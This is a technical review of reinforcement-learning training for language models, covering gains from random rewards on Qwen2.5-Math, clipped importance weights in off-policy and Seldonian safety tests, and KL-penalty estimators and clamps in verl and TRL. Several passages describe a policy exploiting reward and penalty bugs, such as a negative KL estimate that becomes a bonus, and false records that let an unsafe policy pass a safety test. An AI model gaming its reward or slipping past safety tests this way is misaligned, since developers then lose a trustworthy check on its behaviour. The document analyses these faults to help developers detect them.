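Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Shao and colleagues found that answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, nearly half of the gain.

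A prompt has a similar effect. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8 to 8.2 per cent. One of the OLMo models already wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but it was right 21 per cent of the time with code and 40 per cent without, so amplifying that habit would not help.

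This explains well why the same training could help one model and harm another. It is less clear that the clip caused the amplification. If we treat the choice between code and prose as a single two-way choice, with code at 65% and prose at 35%, the log-odds of prose must rise by 0.30 to reach the upper limit and fall by 0.33 to reach the lower one. The pull is only about 1.2 times as strong at the upper limit as at the lower. By this calculation, the clip favours code only slightly at the start, though the bias grows as prose becomes rarer.

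### Runs without the clip

Shao and colleagues disabled the clip in three ways. The first deleted it from the training code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1, so the clip never takes effect. Averaged over several random seeds, the model improved consistently with the clip but showed no meaningful improvement without it.

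Neither kind of run isolates the effect of clipping. The runs with altered batches were stable, but they made one-eighth as many updates, so they may simply have trained less. The runs with the clip deleted varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy. Chen and colleagues used the same main settings and found nearly the reverse, with unclipped runs often improving and clipped runs sometimes declining. They also trained a Llama model that had already been trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Without the clip, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150.

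The clip is therefore not necessary for a gain. That is puzzling at first, because without it the expected gradient under random rewards is exactly zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, explain why a zero average doesn't mean that nothing changes. For a smooth measure of behaviour f and a small step size η, the expected change is approximately

(η²/2) × tr(H × C)

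where H is the curvature of f, C is the covariance of the gradient, and tr adds up the diagonal of their product. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 10 per cent and an update moves its log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance. Its probability becomes 23.2 or 3.9 per cent, which averages 13.6. Starting from 90 per cent, the average falls to 86.4. The formula gives no guarantee that the change will be an improvement.

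Chen and colleagues prove a related result for a choice between two options. Without clipping, random rewards lower expected entropy if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if that probability is higher. A 65 to 35 choice is below this threshold, so random updates would tend to move a run towards one option or the other. That may be why some unclipped runs ended with high accuracy and others did not.

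### Is the bias too small to matter?

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal and works mainly as a regulariser that lowers entropy and keeps training stable. In their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clip never acted on more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the average was about 0.1 per cent, or roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096. With their settings, the raw term in the training objective, which would be there without a clip, is on average at least 17 times larger than the correction that the upper limit adds.

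However, the bound compares only the sizes of the two terms, so it can't rule out the clipping explanation. Under random rewards the raw term averages zero, so it partly cancels as samples accumulate, while a consistent bias adds up. If the correction were one-seventeenth the size of the raw term and always pointed the same way, its total would match the accumulated noise after about 300 independent samples (17 squared), and each batch in the original experiment had 1,024. The corrections surely don't all point the same way, and the raw term may be more than 17 times as large, so this calculation doesn't show that clipping caused the improvement. The unclipped runs that improved are much better evidence against the clipping explanation than the bound is.

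Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, correct rewards would give those n answers a combined push of n(G − n)/G, measured before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues define "damage" as the amount of this push lost under random rewards, and they calculate that the expected damage equals the whole push. With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance of the damage shrinks in the same proportion, which would explain why accurate models train more smoothly.

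But random rewards remove, on average, all of the advantage that correct answers originally had, however accurate the model is. A strong model has less of this advantage to lose, and this account does not explain why it improves.

Shao and colleagues have kept to their view. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they present the clipping bias as an explanation of the gains.

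### Memorised test problems

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little change or a decline on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It also tested for contamination by giving models the opening part of each benchmark problem and checking whether they could complete the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that Qwen completed 54.60 per cent of the problems and Llama 3.80 per cent. Qwen probably could not have completed so many unless it had seen them, or something very close to them, during training.

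The researchers then built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave sustained gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. The weak results on AIME 2025 also suggest that the gains from random rewards depended on memorised answers. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, Yan and colleagues (2026) intervened on Qwen's internal activations and argued that its middle layers retrieve memorised answers.

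Part of the gain may also be recovery from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, sharply lowers the base Qwen models' scores, so the starting score probably understates what the model can do. Shao and colleagues found that even adding meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt could raise the starting score.

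Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't explain the gains, because the distilled Llama model improved while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve in the same way. The Qwen result shows that contamination isn't enough by itself. The Llama result is weak evidence, because they report that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

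### The same coin flips for two models

Mao and colleagues offer better evidence that memorised answers do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, held out 200 for testing, and trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. At the end of general pre-training, the model scored 2.5 per cent. Correct rewards raised that by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint, from after the developers had begun training the model on curated data that included mathematics problems, started at 13.5 per cent, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points.

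The effect varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. Four of the eight runs at that later checkpoint reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues then gave both checkpoints the same answers and the same coin flips, so that neither could benefit from having written better answers. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

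| Answers written by | Model trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The account by Chen and colleagues depends on how many answers in a group are correct, so it can't explain a difference between checkpoints trained on the same answers. The gap between 13.7 and 2.9 points is stronger evidence of that difference than the second row, where nearly all of the average gain comes from the best run. That run gained 66.5 points, and the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each.

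Mao and colleagues also replaced the text of every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The random tokens contained no problems to learn from, so training presumably brought out a way of answering that the model already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be nothing deeper than a better way of producing answers. They also describe a study by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical but hardly helped on MATH when the prompts came from general conversations.

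Using fresh problems rules out recall of particular answers, but not familiarity with the type of problem, because the curated data included similar exercises. The results on these problems also conflict with those on RandomCalculation, where random rewards had no effect. The two projects used different models and different kinds of arithmetic, and the checkpoint results show that a model can respond strongly at one stage of training and hardly at all at another.

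### What is established

Three teams have obtained gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the effect is real. However, Chen and colleagues cite work in which Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit and blamed quirks of the algorithms and evaluations. The random rewards could not have taught the model which answers were correct. In Gupta and Joshi's model of grader error, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Both rates are 0.5 for a coin flip, so the signal is zero. The gains must come from abilities, habits or memories the model already had, and the change in Qwen's use of code is the best-documented example.

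The derivation shows that clipping biases training towards common behaviour when rewards are random, and the fall in entropy suggests the same. But models can improve without clipping. It is unclear whether clipping makes the gains more likely, because the two teams that removed it got conflicting averages from runs that vary widely. Gupta and Joshi also call the question open. One could test it by raising only the upper limit, keeping the number of updates the same and running many more seeds. If clipping drives the gains, they should shrink as the limit rises.

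The practical risk for a developer is a grader that fails unnoticed. Lambert warns that a buggy grader can still push a policy in some direction. Qwen's strongest habit happened to be useful, but a grader returning noise could reinforce a harmful habit just as easily.

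## Clipped importance weights in off-policy learning and safety tests

PPO clips the importance ratio to limit the size of an update. *Off-policy* methods, which learn about one policy from data produced by another, weight each record by the same ratio. Capping that weight can change the method's answer, no matter how much data it has.

Suppose a data policy takes action A 99 per cent of the time and action B 1 per cent. A developer wants to know how well a target policy would do if it took each action half the time. A earns 2 points and B loses 10, so the target policy's true value is −4 points per decision. To estimate this value from the old data, the developer multiplies each recorded reward by the action's weight and averages the results. The weight is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, for A and 0.5/0.01, or 50, for B. With enough data, A contributes 1 point and B contributes 0.01 × 50 × (−10)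 = −5, which gives the correct total of −4.

With little data, the estimate depends on how many Bs turn up. A sample of 100 decisions contains no B about 37 per cent of the time, in which case the estimate is +1. With one B it is −4, and with two it is −9. The variance has no upper limit, because the data policy's probability for an action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

*Truncated importance sampling* replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. If the cap is 5, B contributes only 0.01 × 5 × (−10) = −0.5, and the estimate is +0.5. This is 4.5 points too high, so a policy that loses heavily appears to make a small gain. Capping also reduces the standard deviation over 100 decisions from 5.0 to 0.5, which makes the capped estimate slightly more accurate overall at that sample size. With 10,000 decisions, the uncapped estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the capped one is still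 4.5 points too high. The cap also keeps B's contribution at −0.5 whether the target policy takes B 5 per cent of the time or always. The estimate still falls as B becomes more common, because the policy earns less from A, but it leaves out the extra losses from B.

### The policy that V-trace evaluates

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) shows exactly what a truncated method learns. IMPALA is a DeepMind system in which many actors play games and send their experience to a central learner. By the time the learner uses the experience, its policy may be several updates ahead of the one that produced it. IMPALA corrects for this lag with a method called V-trace.

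The learner keeps an estimate of the future reward from each state. After each step, it compares that estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and it adjusts the estimates until the differences average zero. V-trace multiplies each difference by a weight capped at ρ̄. If the learner can store a separate value for every state, its estimates settle at the value of a policy that takes each action a with probability proportional to

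min(ρ̄ × μ(a), π(a))

where μ is the data policy and π is the target policy. The reason is that action a appears in the data with frequency μ(a) and carries the weight min(ρ̄, π(a)/μ(a)). Multiplying the two gives the expression above, so the learner gets the same average signal as if a policy with those proportions had collected the data.

In the example, the expression is 0.05 for B and 0.5 for A, so V-trace evaluates a policy that takes B about 9 per cent of the time and has a value of +0.9 instead of −4.

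V-trace has a second cap, which limits how strongly later prediction errors change the value estimates of earlier states. The weights it limits are multiplied together over successive steps, so their variance is the most dangerous. Espeholt and colleagues prove that this cap affects the speed of learning but not the values that learning converges to. An engineer can therefore set it low without adding bias, and all the bias from truncation comes from the first cap, ρ̄.

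That error is small when the two policies are similar, and IMPALA helps keep them similar by having its actors copy the latest policy before each new stretch of play. The error is largest for actions that the data policy almost never takes and the target policy takes often. Suppose a cautious data policy takes a catastrophic action once in a million decisions and the target policy takes it half the time. With a cap of 5, the estimate is the value of a policy that takes the action about once in 100,000 decisions, which understates its frequency by a factor of 50,000. The policy update also uses the capped weight, so a sample of B pushes B's probability down too weakly, with a weight of 5 instead of 50. Dual-clip PPO would ignore the sample altogether.

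### Learning from a fixed log

Errors of this kind matter more when nobody collects fresh data. Companies that run search engines and advertising systems log what they showed and how users responded, and they would like to train better policies from these logs alone. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes how this can fail when a learner searches for the policy with the lowest estimated loss. If all losses are positive, a policy that never takes any of the logged actions gives every record a weight of zero, so its estimated loss is zero, the best possible score.

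A cap creates another way to score well. Suppose A costs 1 and B costs 10, the log again contains 1 per cent B, and the cap is 5. The table gives the estimates a very large log would produce. The last column uses *self-normalisation*, which divides the total weighted cost by the total weight.

| How often the policy takes B | True cost | Capped estimate | Capped and self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
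| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Always | 10.00 | 0.50 | 10.00 |

The worst policy has the lowest capped estimate. As with the penalty min(2x, 10), a learner that takes small steps from zero stays at zero, but a search over whole policies chooses B every time.

Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by shifting the losses so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores −1. A cap can then only make a policy look worse than it is. In the example, B now scores 0 and A scores −1, so the learner correctly prefers A. However, a good action also looks worse than it is if the log rarely contains it. They add a penalty for the variance of the estimate, which favours policies close to the one that produced the log. They also warn against setting the cap so low that it clips every weight, because all policies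 then get the same estimate.

Negative losses create a different problem, which the same two researchers analysed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, also from 2015. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 possible outputs, and the logging policy chose outputs at random. The correct output has a loss of −2, and every other output has a loss of −1. If each input appears at most once in the log, a policy can memorise the logged output for each one. Every record then has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated loss is −1,000 or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. They call this *propensity overfitting* because the learner exploits the logged probabilities, or propensities, instead of finding outputs with low losses.

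They add that capping the weights makes matters worse. In this example, with a cap of 5, the memorising policy still scores about −5. The best policy's expected estimate goes from the correct −2 to −0.01, because it agrees with the log only about once in 1,000 records.

Before capping, the average weight should be close to 1 for any policy, so a value far from 1 is a warning sign. It is 1,000 for the memorising policy and 0 for a policy that avoids the log. Self-normalisation divides the estimate by this average, which keeps it within the range of the recorded losses. Training with the self-normalised estimate consistently beat the conventional method on several classification problems. In the table, it ranks the policies correctly, but the estimated loss of the policy that takes B half the time is still only a third of the true value. If the log contained no B, a policy that always takes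 B would have a total weight of zero and therefore no estimate. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool for evaluating policies from logs, though its title favours a different way of reducing variance.

### Caps that protect a safety test

In a statistical safety test, a weight that is too large can be the greater danger. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed *Seldonian* algorithms, which keep the probability of violating a user's safety constraint below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. In simulations of diabetes treatment, a standard learning algorithm often proposed insulin policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any of 200 trials. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with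 High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to language models. Its algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when it can't establish with enough confidence that a candidate model is safe.

Several Seldonian algorithms use importance weights to test a candidate policy on data from the existing one. They estimate the candidate's performance, subtract a margin for statistical uncertainty, and accept the candidate only if the result is at least as good as the existing policy's performance. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines how well such tests withstand false records, which could come from an attacker, a broken sensor or a misread doctor's note. Because weights multiply over steps, a false record of 20 steps, each twice as likely under the candidate as under the existing policy, has a weight of about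 a million and can dominate the average.

Ozisik and Thomas's measure, *α-security*, assumes that an attacker adds a given number of false records in the most damaging way. A test is secure with constant α if a candidate worse than the existing policy remains unlikely to pass when it has to beat that policy by an extra α. α is roughly the most that the false records can raise the candidate's score, so smaller is better. Performance runs from 0 to 1, so with an α of 1 or more, false records could make the worst policy look like the best. They find that α is usually at least 1 for standard tests.

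They then tried two tests on 1,500 records from a simple grid world and from a diabetes simulator. With self-normalised weights, one false record was enough for an unsafe policy to pass. With ordinary weights, it took 49 false records, or about 3 per cent of the enlarged data set. They caution that ordinary weighting is not necessarily more robust. Self-normalised estimates are more accurate, so the unsafe policy's score starts closer to the passing mark.

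Their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user specifies how many false records the test should withstand and the largest acceptable α, and a formula gives the cap. With a strict α, the test with ordinary weights never passed the unsafe policy in these experiments. The self-normalised test withstood 64 false records in the diabetes simulator and failed at 65. With an α of 1, it failed after one record, just as it had without a cap. Ozisik and Thomas gave Panacea the true number of false records, which a real user would have to guess. A strict cap also reduces the weight of genuine records, so the test keeps the existing policy more often, even when the candidate is better.

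With ordinary weights, the cap is a safeguard because performance is never negative. Reducing a weight can only lower the candidate's score, and a low score leaves the trusted policy in place. If a designer applied the same cap to a count of harmful events, it could lower the estimate and make the candidate look safer, as in the cost table.

### Mismatched software in language-model training

Language-model developers face a version of this problem even when their data is fresh. They usually generate answers with a fast serving program and compute gradients with a separate training program. Both load the same model, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A common correction divides each token's probability in the training program by its probability in the serving program, caps that ratio, and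 multiplies the token's gradient by the result.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, give a formula for the bias that remains when developers clip this weight to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. The size of the bias is at most

A_max × G × average of Σ max(0, |p_train − p_serve| − c × p_serve)

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and the average is over contexts. A_max is the largest possible advantage, and G is the largest possible gradient of a token's log-probability. If the serving program gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and the training program gives it 13 per cent, a clip with c = 0.2 leaves 1 percentage point of the 3-point gap uncorrected. If the probabilities were 1 per cent and 50 per cent, as for action B, it would leave 48.8 of the 49 points. Setting c to 0 makes every weight 1, so there is no correction.

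The mismatch was measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 questions, using a high-precision version of the model as the training program. The table shows the bias as a share of the gradient for three number formats on the serving side.

| Serving format | Tokens whose weight is off by more than 0.05 | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| BF16 | 11.5% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
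| FP8 model weights | 34.7% | 11.4% | 5.5% |

Clipping therefore removes nearly all the bias when the mismatch is small, but only about half of it with the coarse FP8 format. If the PPO ratio uses the serving program's probabilities, about one token in ten in that format falls outside PPO's usual interval before training has changed the model. Wu and Xu tested only the first token of each answer and used a made-up advantage, so the bias in a real training run could be quite different.

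### The gradient that clipping removes

A developer can also measure how much of the learning signal the clip discards. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) write PPO's gradient as the unclipped gradient minus the part that clipping removes. They tracked the size of the removed part while training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. This part grew with the overall gradient and fluctuated more late in training, as the data became more off-policy. In a failed run of the same kind, the share of valid tool calls collapsed around steps 250 to 300, and the gradient then exploded.

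The method divides each update by the size of the gradient that clipping removed whenever that size exceeds 1. With this as the only change to GRPO, training stayed stable, while ordinary GRPO training did not. The results support using the removed gradient as a warning sign, but they don't show that it gives early warning, since it rose at the same time as the overall gradient. The method doesn't change the update's direction, so if clipping has removed the samples that would correct a fault, a smaller step only slows the harm.

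Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, point out that a fixed interval clips a changing share of answers as training proceeds. They reset the limits before each batch so that a chosen share of recent ratios would fall outside, and report better results on difficult mathematics problems and a benchmark of household tasks. The drawback for safety is that, although limits based on earlier, steadier ratios would clip a sudden jump, they would widen if the ratios stayed high.

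Dropping the weights entirely sometimes works better than clipping them. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model revise its answers after reading criticism, then trained it to produce the revised answers at the first attempt. The revised answers came from a different distribution, so an unbiased gradient required importance weights. Yet training was more stable and final performance was better with no weights than with full or clipped ones, and Song and colleagues conclude that variance mattered more than bias. Their setting favours ignoring the bias, because the bias pulls the model towards answers it wrote with extra help. The bias is a problem for a safety test when the data comes from a cautious policy and the candidate is reckless, because it then hides the actions that the test should catch.

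## Clips inside the KL penalty of training code

The code that applies a KL penalty often contains clips of its own. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first work to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They subtracted the penalty, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target:

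error = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The error reaches its limit once the divergence is 20 per cent above the target. With a target of 8, β rises by 2 per cent per update whether the divergence is 9.6 or 80. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 116 updates. If β changes once per batch, that is about 6 per cent of a run on the style tasks and 3 per cent of a run on summarisation.

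This clip limits how fast β grows, but not how large it can get. The penalty also rises with the divergence, so even before β changes, a policy at ten times the target divergence gets ten times the penalty of one at the target. The slow adjustment matters more at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference, so its divergence is well below the target and β shrinks by 2 per cent per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to get near the target, β falls to 13 per cent of its starting value and then needs about 102 updates at its maximum growth rate to recover. Control engineers call this kind of build-up "windup".

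Without the clip, a divergence of ten times the target would raise β by 90 per cent in one update, so a single bad estimate could nearly double the penalty. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the original PPO paper had a faster controller, which doubled or halved β. That controller can raise β tenfold in four updates. He adds that developers have since moved back to a small fixed coefficient or no KL penalty, and that Hugging Face has deleted the clipped controller from its training library, TRL. Version 0.5 of verl, an open training library from ByteDance, still has it with the same ±0.2 clip, as does PyTorch's reinforcement learning library. Both replace the 0.1 with a ratio that the user sets, so the maximum growth per update can differ from 2 per cent.

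### Three ways to estimate the divergence

For a sampled token, write d for the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The three common estimators of the divergence are

k1 = d

k2 = d² / 2

k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d

In the earlier example, the reference splits evenly between two tokens and the policy splits 90 to 10. For the rarer token, B, d is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. This gives a k1 of −1.61, a k2 of 1.30, and a k3 of 5 − 1 − 1.61 = 2.39.

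| Estimator | Token A (90%) | Token B (10%) | Average over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The true divergence is 0.37, so k1 and k3 are right on average, but k2 is not. k1 is noisy and, unlike k3, can be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents another unbiased estimator, whose variance is never higher than k1's.

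### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can put a KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. When the estimate is in the reward, the code subtracts it from the score without differentiating it, and the policy gradient then makes tokens with large penalties less likely. When it is in the loss, the code differentiates it directly. PPO normally uses k1 in the reward, and GRPO uses k3 in the loss.

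Either way, each sampled token gets a multiplier. A positive multiplier makes the token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely. The last column below gives the average push on the log-odds of token A, with positive numbers pushing back towards the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Multiplier | Token A | Token B | Average pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | d | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
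| k2 in loss | d | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − e^(−d) | 0.44 | −4.00 | 0.40 |
| k3 in reward | k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | −0.20 |

The correct gradient of the divergence is 0.20. k2 gives this gradient, although its value for the divergence is wrong. k1 in the loss gives the right value but has zero gradient, so it doesn't move the policy toward the reference. k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference, because it penalizes B for being too rare and so makes B rarer.

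Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an estimate of the divergence generally gives the wrong gradient, except with k2. They named TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that might be affected. They also proved that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference to the policy. This gradient still pulls the policy towards the reference, but training with a reward settles on a different policy from the intended one. Losses computed one token at a time are also wrong because they ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

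Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient when the data is fresh. They also pointed out that k3's multiplier in the loss never exceeds 1, however much more common a token becomes, whereas the correct multiplier keeps growing. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, runs with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from runs with no penalty, and k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

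Larger models gave similar results. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four coefficients they tried, as expected from its reversed gradient. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, probably because it adds noise. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better scores. With β at 0.05, Qwen's average scores were 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 per cent higher on college science tests. Llama's were 16 per cent higher on mathematics and 4 per cent higher on science.

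These gradient results all assume data sampled from the current policy. With data from an older policy, every configuration that Shah and colleagues tested is biased. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights that would correct the bias.

### The clamps in verl

In its k3 estimator, verl's current code clips the log-ratio to between −20 and 20, computes k3, and then clips the result to between −10 and 10. Since k3 is never negative, the lower limit of −10 has no effect. k3 reaches the upper limit of 10 before the log-ratio reaches either of its own limits, so the first clip mainly prevents numerical overflow. The code doesn't clip the k1 and k2 estimators.

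k3 reaches 10 at very different distances in the two directions. A token that the policy has made more common gets there when it is about 60,000 times as likely as under the reference. A token that the policy has made rarer gets there when it is only 13.6 times less likely. If the reference gives B a probability of 50 per cent, the clamp takes effect once the policy gives it less than 3.7 per cent.

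When the penalty is in the loss, a token beyond the clamp contributes no gradient. This is a serious problem for k3, because most of its gradient comes from rare tokens with large multipliers. In the 90 to 10 example, B supplies nine-tenths of the gradient. The next table shows what happens as the policy moves further from the even split.

| Policy's probability of A | True divergence | Average of clamped k3 | Pull without clamp | Pull with clamp |
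|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 96% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 97% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.005 |

Between 96 and 97 per cent, the restoring gradient falls by about 97 per cent. The clamped k3 estimate also starts to fall while the true divergence keeps rising, so a developer watching the estimate on a dashboard could conclude that the policy was returning to the reference.

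Suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β is 0.1. Without the clamp, k3 in the loss would hold B at about 4.8 per cent. With the clamp, if a noisy update takes B below 3.7 per cent, the reward pushes about 20 times as hard as the penalty, and B keeps falling. With β at 0.05, the balance point would be 2.4 per cent, already inside the flat region, so the policy gets there even without a noisy update. The damage is limited compared with a correct KL penalty, though, because with β at 0.1 that penalty would itself let B fall to about 0.005 per cent. The clamp removes a protection for rare tokens that k3 provides but the intended penalty does not.

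k3 is worth limiting because at 97 per cent each sample of B has a multiplier of about −16, so a few such samples can dominate an update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3, but steady training with k2. verl also offers "k3+", which reports the clamped k3 value but uses k2's unclamped gradient. At 97 per cent, k3+ has the correct pull of 0.10.

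When the penalty is in the reward, a clamped token still receives a multiplier, but the multiplier stops growing at 10. For a token that the policy has made far too common, this is the same fault as in min(2x, 10), because further drift adds no penalty. For a token that has become too rare, the clamp helps, because k3 in the reward makes the token even rarer and the clamp limits that effect.

The size of β probably matters more than the clamp here. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001. At that setting, the clamped penalty is at most 0.01 per token, while the unclamped k1 penalty would be 0.011 for a token that had become 60,000 times as likely. Neither is much of a deterrent if the reward for a correct answer is 1. In version 0.5, verl's own function for computing penalised rewards uses k1 without a clamp, so its penalty has no such flat region.

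These figures apply only to verl. It is unconfirmed whether OpenRLHF and the current version of TRL clamp their estimates, and at what values. verl credits its penalty function to an earlier version of TRL's code, so that version plausibly has similar clamps, but this is also unconfirmed.

None of these experiments measured whether a policy exploits a clamp. The calculations show what verl's code does once a policy moves far enough from the reference, and it is not unusual in training for one token's probability to fall from 50 to 3 per cent. A developer could measure how often this happens by logging the share of tokens beyond the clamp, weighted by their probability under the reference. Counting only sampled tokens would understate the problem, because the policy has nearly stopped producing the affected tokens. Rerunning the same training with only the outer clamp removed would then show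 whether that clamp changes the final policy.

### When the penalty becomes a bonus

k1 has no clamp in verl and no lower limit, which allows the opposite failure. The average of k1 cannot be negative if the tokens really come from the policy. But text generators often alter the policy's probabilities before sampling, while the training code scores the tokens with the original ones. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the estimated divergence can then turn negative. The reward is r − β × KL, so a negative estimate adds to it, and the policy can raise its reward by making the estimate more negative.

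One cause is *top-k sampling*, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the reference gives two tokens a probability of 45 per cent each. If the policy gives those two 10 per cent each and spreads the rest thinly over many others, sampling still yields one of the two every time. Each draw has a k1 of ln(0.10/0.45), or −1.5, although the policy has moved far from the reference. With β at 0.1, the bonus for an answer of 100 tokens comes to 15. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a standard deviation of 1, so this bonus would far outweigh the reward model's score.

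A minimum length can do the same, because it stops the generator from ending the text early. If the policy puts 99 per cent on the end marker and 1 per cent on a word to which the reference gives 80 per cent, the generator has to choose the word, and k1 is −4.4. (Hugging Face describes the policy moving probability away from the end marker, but that alone would make the estimate positive.)

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with top-k and nucleus sampling turned off and no minimum length. Nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, causes the same mismatch. Switching to k2 or k3 would keep the estimate from going negative but would not make it accurate. According to PyTorch's documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored.

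Hugging Face adds that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the real task, but gives no measurements. In a forum post, *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported an estimated divergence of −5,529.82 and TRL's warning that negative values may precede failed training. The run then crashed. The average probability ratio in one batch had reached about 2 × 10^15, so something more basic was probably wrong. The post is therefore weak evidence that the policy had learned to collect the bonus. The user had tried other fixes besides setting a minimum length.

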